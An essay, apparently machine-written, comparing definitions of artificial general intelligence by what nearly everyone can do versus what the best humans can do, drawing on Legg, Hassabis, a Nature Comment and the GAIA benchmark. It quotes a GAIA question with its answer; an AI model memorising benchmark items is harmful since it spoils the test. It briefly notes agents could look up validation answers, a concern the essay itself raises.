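# The bar for general intelligence: what nearly everyone can do, or what some people can do

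## What "as good as a human" leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do many different kinds of cognitive work, as people can, rather than a single kind such as playing chess. Because people are the standard example of general intelligence, most definitions of AGI compare the machine with them. But almost any adult can follow a story or plan a journey, while very few can discover a new law of physics. A machine "as good as a human" might therefore be one that can do what nearly everyone can do, or one that can do anything that any person has done.

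Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, uses both comparisons and gives them separate names. In a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he described "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Beyond that is superintelligence, which he describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all areas, though he admits that every definition of it he has tried had serious problems.

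Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast he traces to his blog in 2009. He expects full AGI "three, four, five, six years later", and within a decade. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, that means between 2031 and 2034. Choosing one definition over the other therefore shifts the arrival date of AGI by three to six years, without changing what Legg expects machines to do. He says people often tell him that AGI is three years away, or twenty, and turn out to be using the word differently, though he agrees with some of them about what will happen.

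The term "AGI" doesn't specify how able a machine must be, partly because Legg suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a name for a field of study. It became the name of a kind of machine later, when people online began asking when AGI would arrive.

Legg first tried to define intelligence by mathematics alone, as he recalled in an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). His measure rates an agent on how well it performs across a vast range of possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. But how simple an environment is depends on the computer used to describe it, the "reference machine", and the mathematics doesn't favour any particular machine. Legg came to think that the natural way to choose one was to look to human intelligence in the environments people live in, since everyone knows that it exists and has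 changed the world. This leaves the choice of which humans to use just as open.

### Two bars

Let p(t) be the share of people who can do a cognitive task t. The shared-ability bar is the standard set by tasks with p(t) near 1, the ones nearly all people can do. The best-human bar is the standard set by every task with p(t) above 0, that is, every cognitive task that at least some person can do. In symbols, with ε for a small allowance:

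S = {t : p(t) ≥ 1 − ε}  (shared-ability bar)

B = {t : p(t) > 0}  (best-human bar)

Without the allowance, S would be empty, because it would exclude every task that newborns or people in comas can't do. Every task in S is also in B, so a machine that clears the best-human bar also clears the shared-ability bar. One can also set the cut-off anywhere in between, much as definitions that name a percentile of adults do, and lowering it from 1 can only add tasks.

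Legg's word "typically" does not set a cut-off. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a news summary of the interview, refers to tasks "most humans" typically perform, which, taken literally, means any p(t) above one half. Legg himself also talks of basic things we would expect "almost anybody" to do. That reading fits his reasoning better, since his objection to a higher bar is that a lot of people would fail it. With a cut-off of one half, a task that 60 per cent of people can do would count, and 40 per cent of people would fail it.

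In the test Legg proposes, the machine first takes a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or two, or longer, looking for anything cognitive that people can typically do and the machine cannot. The team may look inside the system. Legg calls the machine a minimal AGI only if the team finds nothing.

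Defining p(t) still involves some awkward choices. If it counts only living people, Einstein's discovery of general relativity may drop out of B, which is surely not what anyone who appeals to Einstein intends, so B has to cover everyone who has ever lived. The wording of a task also matters. Nearly every literate adult can write a story, but few can write one that a magazine would buy, so rewording the tasks can raise the bar a long way without changing the cut-off. "Can do" here means can do now, without years of further training.

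Suppose a population consists of three people, Ana, Bo and Carl. All three can follow a recipe and plan a trip, but only Ana can prove theorems, only Bo can speak Mandarin, and only Carl can compose fugues. A system would need two of these skills to match what everyone can do, and all five to match what at least one person can do.

| | Follow a recipe | Plan a trip | Prove theorems | Speak Mandarin | Compose fugues | Total |
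|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 5 |
| Bo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 of 5 |
| Carl | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| p(t) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |

All three people pass the shared-ability bar, which has two tasks, but each falls two tasks short of the best-human bar, which has five. Only a composite human, an imagined person with Ana's theorems, Bo's Mandarin and Carl's fugues, could pass it. With a hundred people, two shared skills and one private skill each, the best-human bar has 102 tasks and each person can do three of them. Real skills overlap far more than this, so the example exaggerates the gap, but adding people can never shorten the list of tasks.

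A machine that can only follow recipes and plan trips clears the shared-ability bar, although it can do less than Ana, Bo or Carl. A machine that can follow recipes, prove theorems, speak Mandarin and compose fugues but cannot plan a trip fails both bars, although it can do four of the five tasks, more than any of the three people. This mix of great strengths and weaknesses at things people find easier is called a jagged profile. Legg described the AI systems of late 2025 in similar terms, saying they spoke about 150 languages, which no person does, but were shaky at counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. Neither bar measures how much a machine can do, because a machine fails either one if it lacks a single required ability.

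### "Humans can prove theorems"

People switch from one bar to the other without noticing, and grammar makes this easy. "Humans can prove theorems" is a generic sentence, a general statement without "all", "most" or "some". *Generics*, by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, explains that such sentences make claims about kinds, not particular individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "all" or "most" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" cannot. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only mature females do.

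No threshold on the share of members separates true generics from false ones, so a generic cannot be a loose way of saying "enough of them do". *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, an experimental study of generics, reports that the share of exceptions a true generic tolerates runs from zero ("ants are insects") to about 99 per cent ("sharks attack people"). Yet "ducks lay eggs" is true and "ducks are female" is false, even though every duck that lays eggs is female. "What humans can do", read as a generic, therefore picks out neither S nor B, nor any bar set by a cut-off between them.

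The same study reports an earlier experiment in which adults accepted 96 per cent of sentences like "tigers have stripes", 85 per cent of those like "ducks lay eggs", and 77 per cent of those like "sharks attack people". In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) surveyed the standard examples and found that people endorsed at least some of them less than earlier researchers had supposed. Some listeners may well reject "humans can prove theorems", then, and those who accept it may take it to apply more widely than it should. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants judged scientific conclusions in generic form to apply more widely than similar conclusions in the past tense or hedged with "might". That study concerned research findings, not abilities, so it bears on this case only by analogy.

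Generics also can't be reliably combined. Lions have manes, and lions suckle their cubs, but hardly any lion does both. Similarly, "humans prove theorems" and "humans compose fugues" can both be true even if no one person does both. Anyone who lists such truths and calls the list "human ability" has built the composite human, probably without meaning to.

Someone might argue that a human-level machine can do what humans can do, that humans can prove theorems, and that a human-level machine can therefore prove theorems. If "what humans can do" refers throughout to humans as a kind, the conclusion follows, but the first premise then sets a standard that hardly anyone alive would meet. The conclusion does not follow if the listener accepted that premise while picturing a neighbour or a colleague. This does not refute the best-human bar, since its defenders may deliberately mean humans as a kind,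 but they need to argue for that bar because the wording alone does not justify it.

### One person, everybody, or the brain

A further ambiguity concerns the unit of comparison, the thing one holds the machine up against.

The human in "as good as a human" might be one person. A machine matches Ana if it can do everything she can do, which includes proving theorems but not speaking Mandarin. Matching Bo takes a different set of skills. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than a human at many of them and will look "very super-human". It also mentions a looser sense, in which a machine lacks some human skills but is competitive with a human because its superhuman talents make up for them. The machine that could not plan a trip might count as human-level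 in this looser sense while failing both bars.

"A human" might mean the whole population. The two bars are then the tasks that everyone can do and the tasks that at least one person can do. In practice nobody tests all of humanity, so someone must pick a sample, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* lists "which humans set the standard" among the things still open to debate. A population can also mean people working together, and thousands of people can build a particle accelerator that no one could build alone. For such a task p(t) is 0, so even the best-human bar leaves it out.

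The unit could also be the kind of brain that people share. On this view, one mathematician's proof is evidence of what human brains can do, even if the rest of us could not have produced it. Legg gives this kind of reason for having a category of full AGI. He says a machine that can do what people typically can does not show that its builders know all the "recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary feats, whereas a machine that covers the full spectrum of human ability would. His co-founder Demis Hassabis also uses the brain as the reference point when he defines AGI.

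These units nest. Write D for what one ordinary person can do and K for what the human kind of brain could do under the best conditions. Then

S ⊆ D ⊆ B ⊆ K.

In the example, S has two tasks, D has three and B has five. The size of K is unknown, since it presumably includes theories and works of art that no one has produced yet. That seems to make the brain the most demanding unit, but ordinary people may still qualify under it. If Ana could have learned to compose fugues given Carl's upbringing, then she has the capacity even though she lacks the skill. Whether most people are in Ana's position is a question of fact.

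### Minsky's average man and Nilsson's jobs

Both ways of speaking are much older than Legg's terms. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leading figure in the field, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky's examples of what it would do were reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight. His standard was one ordinary person, although many people in 1970 could not have greased a car.

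Minsky also described a higher level. He said the machine would begin to educate itself and would reach "genius level" within a few months. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was optimistic, and several said they would need fifteen years. Minsky and Legg differ in how far apart they place the two levels. Which level a forecast calls human-level matters little if genius follows the average by a few months, but a good deal if the gap is three to six years.

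In 2005, Nils Nilsson, whom Darrach names as one of the men who had headed the Shaky project, proposed a different measure, the "employment test". As quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, the test requires AI programs to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson then relaxed the test so that programs need only have the potential to do the jobs, without actually being employed in them. He also wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of these jobs, rather than a separate program for each.

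His sample of 22 jobs runs from dishwasher, hand packer and security guard to financial examiner, geographer and marriage counsellor. Foresight Institute observes that the average person could start some of them at once, while others take specialised training and years of experience. Some of the jobs therefore have a p(t) near 1 and others a p(t) close to 0, and a machine that has to do all of them must meet something close to the best-human bar for paid work.

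Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, and added, "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans as a group do, but it would be hard to find one person who had done all 22.

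## The case for judging by what nearly everyone can do

Nilsson assumed that the standard for a machine should include any job that some humans do. People who would judge by what nearly everyone can do disagree, for four main reasons. First, people are our model of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them must be a definition of something else. Second, calling a genius's standard "human-level" is misleading. Third, common abilities are better evidence of generality than rare ones. Fourth, a very high bar makes it hard to see how much machines have progressed.

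### People as the paradigm case

A paradigm case is an example so central to a concept that any definition excluding it must be wrong. If a definition of "bird" left out sparrows, we would change the definition. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, four academics at the University of California San Diego treat people as a paradigm case of general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They think we can recognise clear cases even though no sharp test separates general intelligence from its absence. People have it, but a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

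Their case against the best-human bar has four steps:

1. Ordinary people are the clearest examples of general intelligence.
2. A correct definition must include the clearest examples of the thing it defines.
3. The best-human bar excludes every individual person.
4. So the best-human bar is not a correct definition of general intelligence.

The third step concerns an ambiguity in a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Chen and colleagues ask what "a human" means here. If it means a top expert in each task, Marie Curie fails because she was no expert in number theory, despite her Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry. If it means a composite human who is competent at everything, Albert Einstein fails because he couldn't speak Mandarin. Nobody wants a definition on which Curie or Einstein lacked general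 intelligence, so both readings are too demanding.

The Comment requires a generally intelligent system to have breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. An article for the university by Erika Johnson lists four things that the Comment does not require: perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields; mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task; a humanlike way of working, since the brain is only one way to build a thinking system; and superintelligence.

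Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The "Turing-test level" requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that the best large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already reach the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. None of these levels matches the shared-ability bar. Most adults would fail the expert level, and a machine could converse well enough to meet the lowest level yet be unable to do many things that nearly everyone can do.

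The most direct way to resist the argument is to deny that people are general at all. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, raise this doubt about definitions that require a machine to do everything a human can do, and conclude that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. Chen and colleagues call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied to their Comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He thought the assumption that people have general intelligence was the step that mattered, and doubted that Alan Turing would have shared it, though the Comment supposes he did.

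Denying that human intelligence is general does not support the best-human bar, and pointing this out is a better reply than setting the denial aside. If even Einstein's intelligence was not general, then a list of everything humans have ever done is only a longer list of human specialities, not a measure of generality. Someone who holds this view should stop using "as good as a human" as the test of generality, whether the bar is what nearly everyone can do or what the best can do. Goldfeder and colleagues take roughly this position, since they want the field to embrace specialisation.

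Other critics object to judging by behaviour. Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous post, points out that a large enough look-up table could in principle pair every typed question with a good answer, and no one would call the table intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the statistical prediction of text is enough to explain what language models do, without any appeal to understanding. Chen and colleagues had said that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Maudlin answers that we also know other people have human brains, and that this is relevant evidence and not a bias. If he is right, no list of tasks is enough, whether the tasks are easy or hard, so the objection doesn't help anyone choose between the two bars.

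### How much the paradigm case proves

The argument seems to me sound as far as it goes, but it supports less than its defenders may want. Suppose that a definition consists of a list R of tasks, all of which a system must be able to do, and that we want at least a share 1 − ε of people to meet it. Anyone who can do every task on the list can do each one of them, so each task must have p(t) ≥ 1 − ε. That means

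R ⊆ S.

The list of required tasks may include only tasks that nearly everyone can do, which rules out general relativity. But this argument doesn't require the list to include all such tasks. A list with "follow a recipe" as its only entry would also admit nearly everyone. The list must require enough to exclude a calculator, but a very short list can do that.

The full shared-ability bar may even be too demanding by the same standard. Suppose S contains 100 tasks, 99 per cent of people can do each one, and failures are independent. Only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of people could then do all 100, so a bar made only of tasks that nearly everyone can do would exclude most people. The true share would be higher because real failures cluster, as when someone who can't read fails many tasks. Still, anyone who takes the paradigm case seriously has to shorten the list or allow some failures.

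A definition can also require competence in a certain number of domains without specifying which ones. If it required at least five, Curie, Einstein and most ordinary people would qualify, though through different skills. Chen and colleagues' criteria of breadth and depth work this way, so a machine can meet them while lacking something that nearly everyone can do. Legg's test for minimal AGI is stricter, because a single missing ability of this kind disqualifies the machine. Both take ordinary people as their reference point, but this difference explains how Legg could still be forecasting minimal AGI in December 2025, while Chen and colleagues announced two months later that machines already had general intelligence.

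Daniel Story, another philosopher replying under the Daily Nous post, noticed a tension in the Comment, which first characterises AGI by the cognitive tasks humans do and later dismisses the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias". Some human cognitive tasks involve moving about and handling things, so the characterisation would seem to include them. Chen and colleagues reply to the general worry about needing a body with the case of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires movement, and an equally good one to any bar that lists movement among the required tasks. That could include the shared-ability bar, depending on what one counts as cognitive.

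Ordinary people are the clearest example of general intelligence, so a definition of it must not exclude them. This rules out defining it by what only the best humans can do. It does not establish that the bar should be what nearly everyone can do, because ordinary people could meet many other standards too.

### Calling genius "human-level"

According to the equivocation argument, people who use the best-human bar should not present it as human level. Its premises are that "anything a human can do" sounds like a description of normal ability, and that, taken literally, the phrase covers Einstein's physics and the best work in every other field, and so describes nobody. If someone says that AGI is the point at which machines match humans, and that machines are nowhere near it, the listener hears that machines are nowhere near the abilities of an ordinary person, even though the speaker may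 have shown only that they are nowhere near those of a genius.

One version of the argument, which circulated online in 2025, came with new labels to prevent the mistake. "Baby AGI" is a system whose ability to solve novel problems is well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons at a human level but may lack abilities such as long-term memory, perception or continual learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. A machine that matched the best people in every field would instead be called "weak ASI" (artificial superintelligence). By these definitions, baby AGI already existed in 2025 and weak AGI was close.

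None of the three AGI labels exactly matches the standard of what nearly everyone can do. Strong AGI comes closest, but it compares the machine with one average person, and only on tasks done at a computer. Baby AGI has no list of tasks. Someone could fully accept the complaint about misleading words and still have several standards to choose from.

The obvious objection is that a definition misleads nobody if it is stated openly, as Legg's definition of "full AGI" is. I think this is correct about careful authors. Defenders of the low standard reply that definitions tend to get lost before they reach the public, and that generic phrases like "what humans can do" make the loss hard to notice. That is plausible, but it applies just as well to low standards. Opponents add that "AGI" meant something formidable long before chatbots, so the low standard is the misleading one.

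AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two claims made after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. A listener who took "AGI" to mean a machine as good as the best physicists would have misunderstood what they were claiming, or at least what they had evidence for.

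*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the *Nature* Comment, similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and associate with the robots of science fiction. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the Comment's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, writers can avoid equivocation by naming the abilities they mean. This argument gives no reason to prefer a low bar to a high one, as long as the label matches the bar.

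### What common abilities reveal

The diagnosis argument does give such a reason. In this argument, abilities are symptoms, and the question is which of them are the best evidence of an underlying general intelligence.

1. Specialist skills depend on particular training that few people have had.
2. Nearly everyone acquires the shared abilities, in spite of great differences in upbringing, schooling and culture.
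3. An ability that appears after so many kinds of life is unlikely to be the product of one particular kind of training.
4. So the shared abilities are better evidence of what is general in human intelligence than specialist skills are.

A herder in Mongolia and an accountant in Lisbon can both notice when a story doesn't make sense and improvise when a tool breaks. Only the accountant can complete a Portuguese tax return, but that mainly reflects what she studied.

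But an ability can be common without being general. Nearly everyone recognises faces, and people may do so with brain machinery used for little else. Nearly everyone has also spent years hearing speech and handling objects, so even people with very different lives share much of the same practice. *Turing cycles* uses the history of intelligence testing to warn how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing, and a list of shared abilities may tempt us to do the same. A defender can reply by counting only the shared abilities that involve coping with something new, such as improvising with the broken tool. That seems right to me. But then coping with the new is what matters, and the fact that everyone can do it only helps rule out expensive training as the explanation.

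The argument has a further problem when applied to machines, because its second premise is about how people acquire abilities. A company could train a machine on exactly the tasks that nearly everyone can do, and the machine's success would then reflect particular training just as much as a person's ability to complete a tax return does. A machine's failure at these tasks is more informative. We expect a person who can pass a bar exam to be able to find a figure on a website and copy it down. If a machine passes the exam but cannot find the figure, its exam result must mean something different from a person's. Testing the abilities that nearly everyone has is therefore a better way to find out what a machine lacks than to prove that it lacks nothing.

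### GAIA, a test made of tasks easy for people

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) built a test, *GAIA*, on this line of thought. They observed that test designers kept looking for tasks that were ever harder for people, although such tasks are not necessarily hard for machines. Their example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on it, close to the estimated 89.8 per cent for experts and far above the 34.5 per cent for non-specialists. Very hard tasks can also be difficult to mark, since few people in the world could check some mathematical proofs.

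Mialon and colleagues chose tasks that were tedious but conceptually simple for people, with short answers that were easy to check. They proposed that the arrival of AGI depends on a system being as robust as "the average human" on such questions. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was a co-author. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Goldfeder that questions whether humans are general, though someone can doubt that humans are general and still think a test of simple tasks is useful.

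GAIA has 466 questions at three levels, which differ mainly in how many steps and tools the answer takes. One of the easiest is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on a stomach bacterium in acne patients between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote it used a browser and found the answer, 90, in eight steps and eight minutes. A question at the hardest level starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. Answering it means identifying the astronaut who appears smaller, finding the group he trained with, and working out which of the members who went to space spent the least time there, and how many minutes that was.

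When GAIA launched in November 2023, people scored 92 per cent overall and GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let it browse the web and run code, scored 15 per cent. A system submitted on 3 June 2026 scored 93.36 per cent, slightly above the human score, on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the official record for the 300 questions whose answers are private.

| Correct answers (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
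|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 (Mialon and colleagues) | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| Human annotators, 2023 (Mialon and colleagues) | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| Top system, June 2026 (Hugging Face) | 97.9 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 93.4 |

The annotators who produced the human score all lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not a sample of average humans. The score also came from the process of checking the questions. Two new annotators answered each question, and it counted as valid only if at least one of them agreed with the question's author and any disagreement came from a mistake. Questions that both annotators got wrong were therefore excluded, so the score could not have been below 50 per cent. For the score to be 92 per cent, one of the two must have made a mistake on roughly one valid question in six.

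Language is a bigger obstacle to treating GAIA as a sample of what nearly everyone can do. Every question is in English, and Mialon and colleagues say that 80 per cent of the world's population does not speak English. Taken literally, p(t) for a GAIA question is therefore at most about 0.2. One can translate the questions, but many rely on English web pages. GAIA tests something closer to what educated, English-speaking internet users can do with some patience.

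The top system combines four models from different developers, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the table compares it with the average of single people. The "v22" in its name suggests many revisions, and a team that keeps submitting new versions can learn which changes raise the score on those particular questions. Steel.dev's *GAIA*, an independent tracker, notes that top entries are usually combinations of this kind, so one can't credit the score to any one model.

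Independent runs give lower figures. The best score on Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard whose team reproduces results itself, was 64.85 per cent when its newest models dated from August 2025. On the group's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate agent scores 79.2 per cent, and 0.75 out of 1 for consistency across repeated runs. Consistency is relevant to the "robustness" that Mialon and colleagues cared about, although nobody seems to have measured it in people on the same questions. The 64.85 per cent comes from GAIA's 165 public validation questions. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) warns that an agent with web access could look up the answers to those, so the true figure could be lower still. But the score predates the models released since August 2025, so it may understate what a single model can do now.

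If we accept the 93 per cent, a machine has met the standard that Mialon and colleagues proposed in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. We could conclude either that AGI is here or that GAIA covers too little of what people can do. I find the second conclusion more plausible. Every GAIA answer is a number or a few words, and no question requires an assistant to do more on a website than click, so the test excludes even booking a meeting. Mialon and colleagues called GAIA only a first step, and under Legg's procedure a team spends months looking for other failures after a machine has passed its tests. The 15 per cent in 2023 was strong evidence that something was missing but, as we would expect from the diagnosis argument, the 93 per cent in 2026 is weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

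### The warning argument

Defenders' remaining argument for the lower bar is practical. Many people treat the arrival of AGI as the time to start worrying, or at least preparing. Machines will have large effects well before they match the best person in every field. If "AGI" means matching the best people, those waiting for it will start preparing only after those effects have begun, and until then they will hear that AGI is still a long way off.

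The pace of recent progress lends this some support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months, meaning that top scores leave little room to improve. A bar that looks remote may soon be within reach. But the same report undermines part of the argument, because the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Anyone following that score had plenty of warning. People miss progress on a hard test only if they check whether a machine has passed it and ignore how its score is changing.

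A low bar can also cause a false alarm. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, describes an exchange from around the start of 2026. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra was among many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI who disagreed, though one would expect such people to welcome an early alarm. She asked for clearer milestones. If the public hears that AGI has arrived and then sees little change, it may well pay less attention to the next announcement.

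Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that the term AGI is very useful. When asked to define it, people disagree about whether AGI must match humans or exceed them, whether it must do so on most tasks or all, and whether the point is to do valuable work or to learn as efficiently as people do. She notes that these differences might have mattered little if machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human. A machine with uneven abilities can meet one definition years before another.

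A defender can reply by giving each level its own name, as Legg does with minimal and full AGI. That would address most of the worry and require only a few more terms. The defender would also be conceding that the usefulness of an alarm is a reason to label machines a certain way, not evidence of what general intelligence is.

The shared-ability bar can also hide progress, because a machine that lacks just one ability stays below it. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 15 per cent on GAIA, against 92 per cent for people. Someone who looked only at that result might have concluded there was little to prepare for, but the same model was then within four points of the experts on MMLU.

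## The case for judging by what some people can do

A list of what nearly everyone can do leaves out most of what people spend years learning, such as how to diagnose a rare illness, draft a contract or prove a theorem. The simplest objection to the shared-ability bar is that these are human abilities too. Doctors are human, so a machine that can't diagnose rare illnesses lacks a human ability.

That is true, but Marie Curie lacked plenty of human abilities too, so lacking one can't be enough to rule a machine out. A better version of the objection is that nearly every adult has some speciality, even though the speciality differs from person to person. In the earlier example, the machine that cleared the shared-ability bar could do less than Ana, Bo or Carl, so "human-level" is an odd name for it.

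This is a good reason to want some speciality from the machine, but not to want every speciality, as the best-human bar requires. The best-known argument for requiring them all comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### Hassabis's argument from the brain

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI is a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean ..." (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). The system should be able to come up with breakthrough conjectures as well as prove other people's, because humans have done both. It should also be able to find a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and start a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than produce a pastiche of old ones. Hassabis also included the physical skill of elite athletes, so his definition goes beyond even the best-human bar,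 which covers only cognitive tasks.

His argument has five steps:

1. The human brain is the only thing we know to have general intelligence, so it is our only proof that general intelligence is possible.
2. Einstein's brain and Mozart's brain were human brains.
3. So the human kind of brain can produce new physics and new music.
4. A machine matches that proof only if it can do whatever the human kind of brain can do.
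5. So a machine that can't produce new physics and new music is not yet AGI.

Hassabis's own wording of the third step was "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture."

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first, because an example that proves a thing possible usually has many features that the thing doesn't need. Birds, for example, proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but an aeroplane doesn't have to be able to land on a twig to count as flying.

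The fourth step makes more sense as advice to engineers. Nobody knows exactly which features of the brain make it general. A machine might handle every ordinary task because its makers gave it millions of examples, and still lack something that brains have. Nobody can supply examples of a theory that doesn't exist yet, so asking the machine for one may show that something is missing. Hassabis says that by "general" he means able to learn new knowledge in any domain, and on that view Einstein's physics is a symptom of the ability that matters. This is the diagnosis argument again, except that Hassabis looks for the symptom among the rarest abilities rather than the most common ones.

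### From some brains to this kind of brain

How much one reads into "this kind of brain can find relativity" determines whether it means the same as "some brain of this kind can find relativity".

The claim that a human brain can make a discovery like Einstein's may mean only that having a human brain doesn't make the discovery impossible. One example is enough to show that. But the claim may also mean that any healthy human brain could have made the discovery with the right upbringing, which one example doesn't show. Similarly, some people run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but it doesn't follow that most people could. We also can't tell from Einstein's existence how far training can turn ordinary people into specialists.

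Suppose Hassabis needs only the weaker meaning. He still wants one system that can do these things "across all these domains", and here the logic fails. Let C(x, t) mean that person x can do task t. History shows that for every task on the list there was somebody who could do it:

∀t ∃x C(x, t).

What the argument needs is somebody who could do every task on the list:

∃x ∀t C(x, t).

Different people's achievements don't imply that one person could match them all. Einstein showed that a human brain can find general relativity, and Mozart showed that one can write *Don Giovanni*, but nobody has shown that a single brain can do both. So the existence proof, the most attractive part of the argument, is missing for a composite human who combines the best abilities of different people.

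A defender can answer that Hassabis said the system must "potentially" do these things. The same kind of brain became Einstein after one life and Mozart after another, so on this view a machine has to match a design that can turn into either. This is a reasonable reply, but if we judge the human design by the best that any brain has done, we should judge the neural-network design the same way. One neural network predicts the shapes of proteins, another plays Go better than any person, and others translate Japanese. Hassabis wants a single machine to match what many different brains have done. The existence of the brain doesn't justify that requirement, though there may be other good reasons to want such a machine.

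### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a way to test whether a system meets his definition. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes an early version from January 2025, when he noted that machines could play Go at world-champion level and asked whether a machine could have invented the game, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive something like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. On other occasions he has put the cut-off at 1901.

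The two cut-off dates make for quite different tests. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, his 1905 theory of space, time and the speed of light, and his 1907 idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A system with the 1911 cut-off could read both and would have to find the rest of general relativity, chiefly that matter curves space and time, and the equations that describe how. A system with the 1901 cut-off would have neither idea, so special relativity is the natural first target.

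The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises an argument about why this matters by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at the first two and at picking a cause from a list of known candidates, but can't invent a cause that nobody yet has the words for. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. In his account, the hardest step was coming up with the box, which Einstein did by imagining how it would feel to fall freely. If he is right, a machine with a 1911 cut-off would already have been given that step.

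Zahavy also points out that Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost all the data, so there was very little evidence that a new theory was needed. The known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet named Vulcan. He argues that a machine that learns by reducing its errors would also have added the planet.

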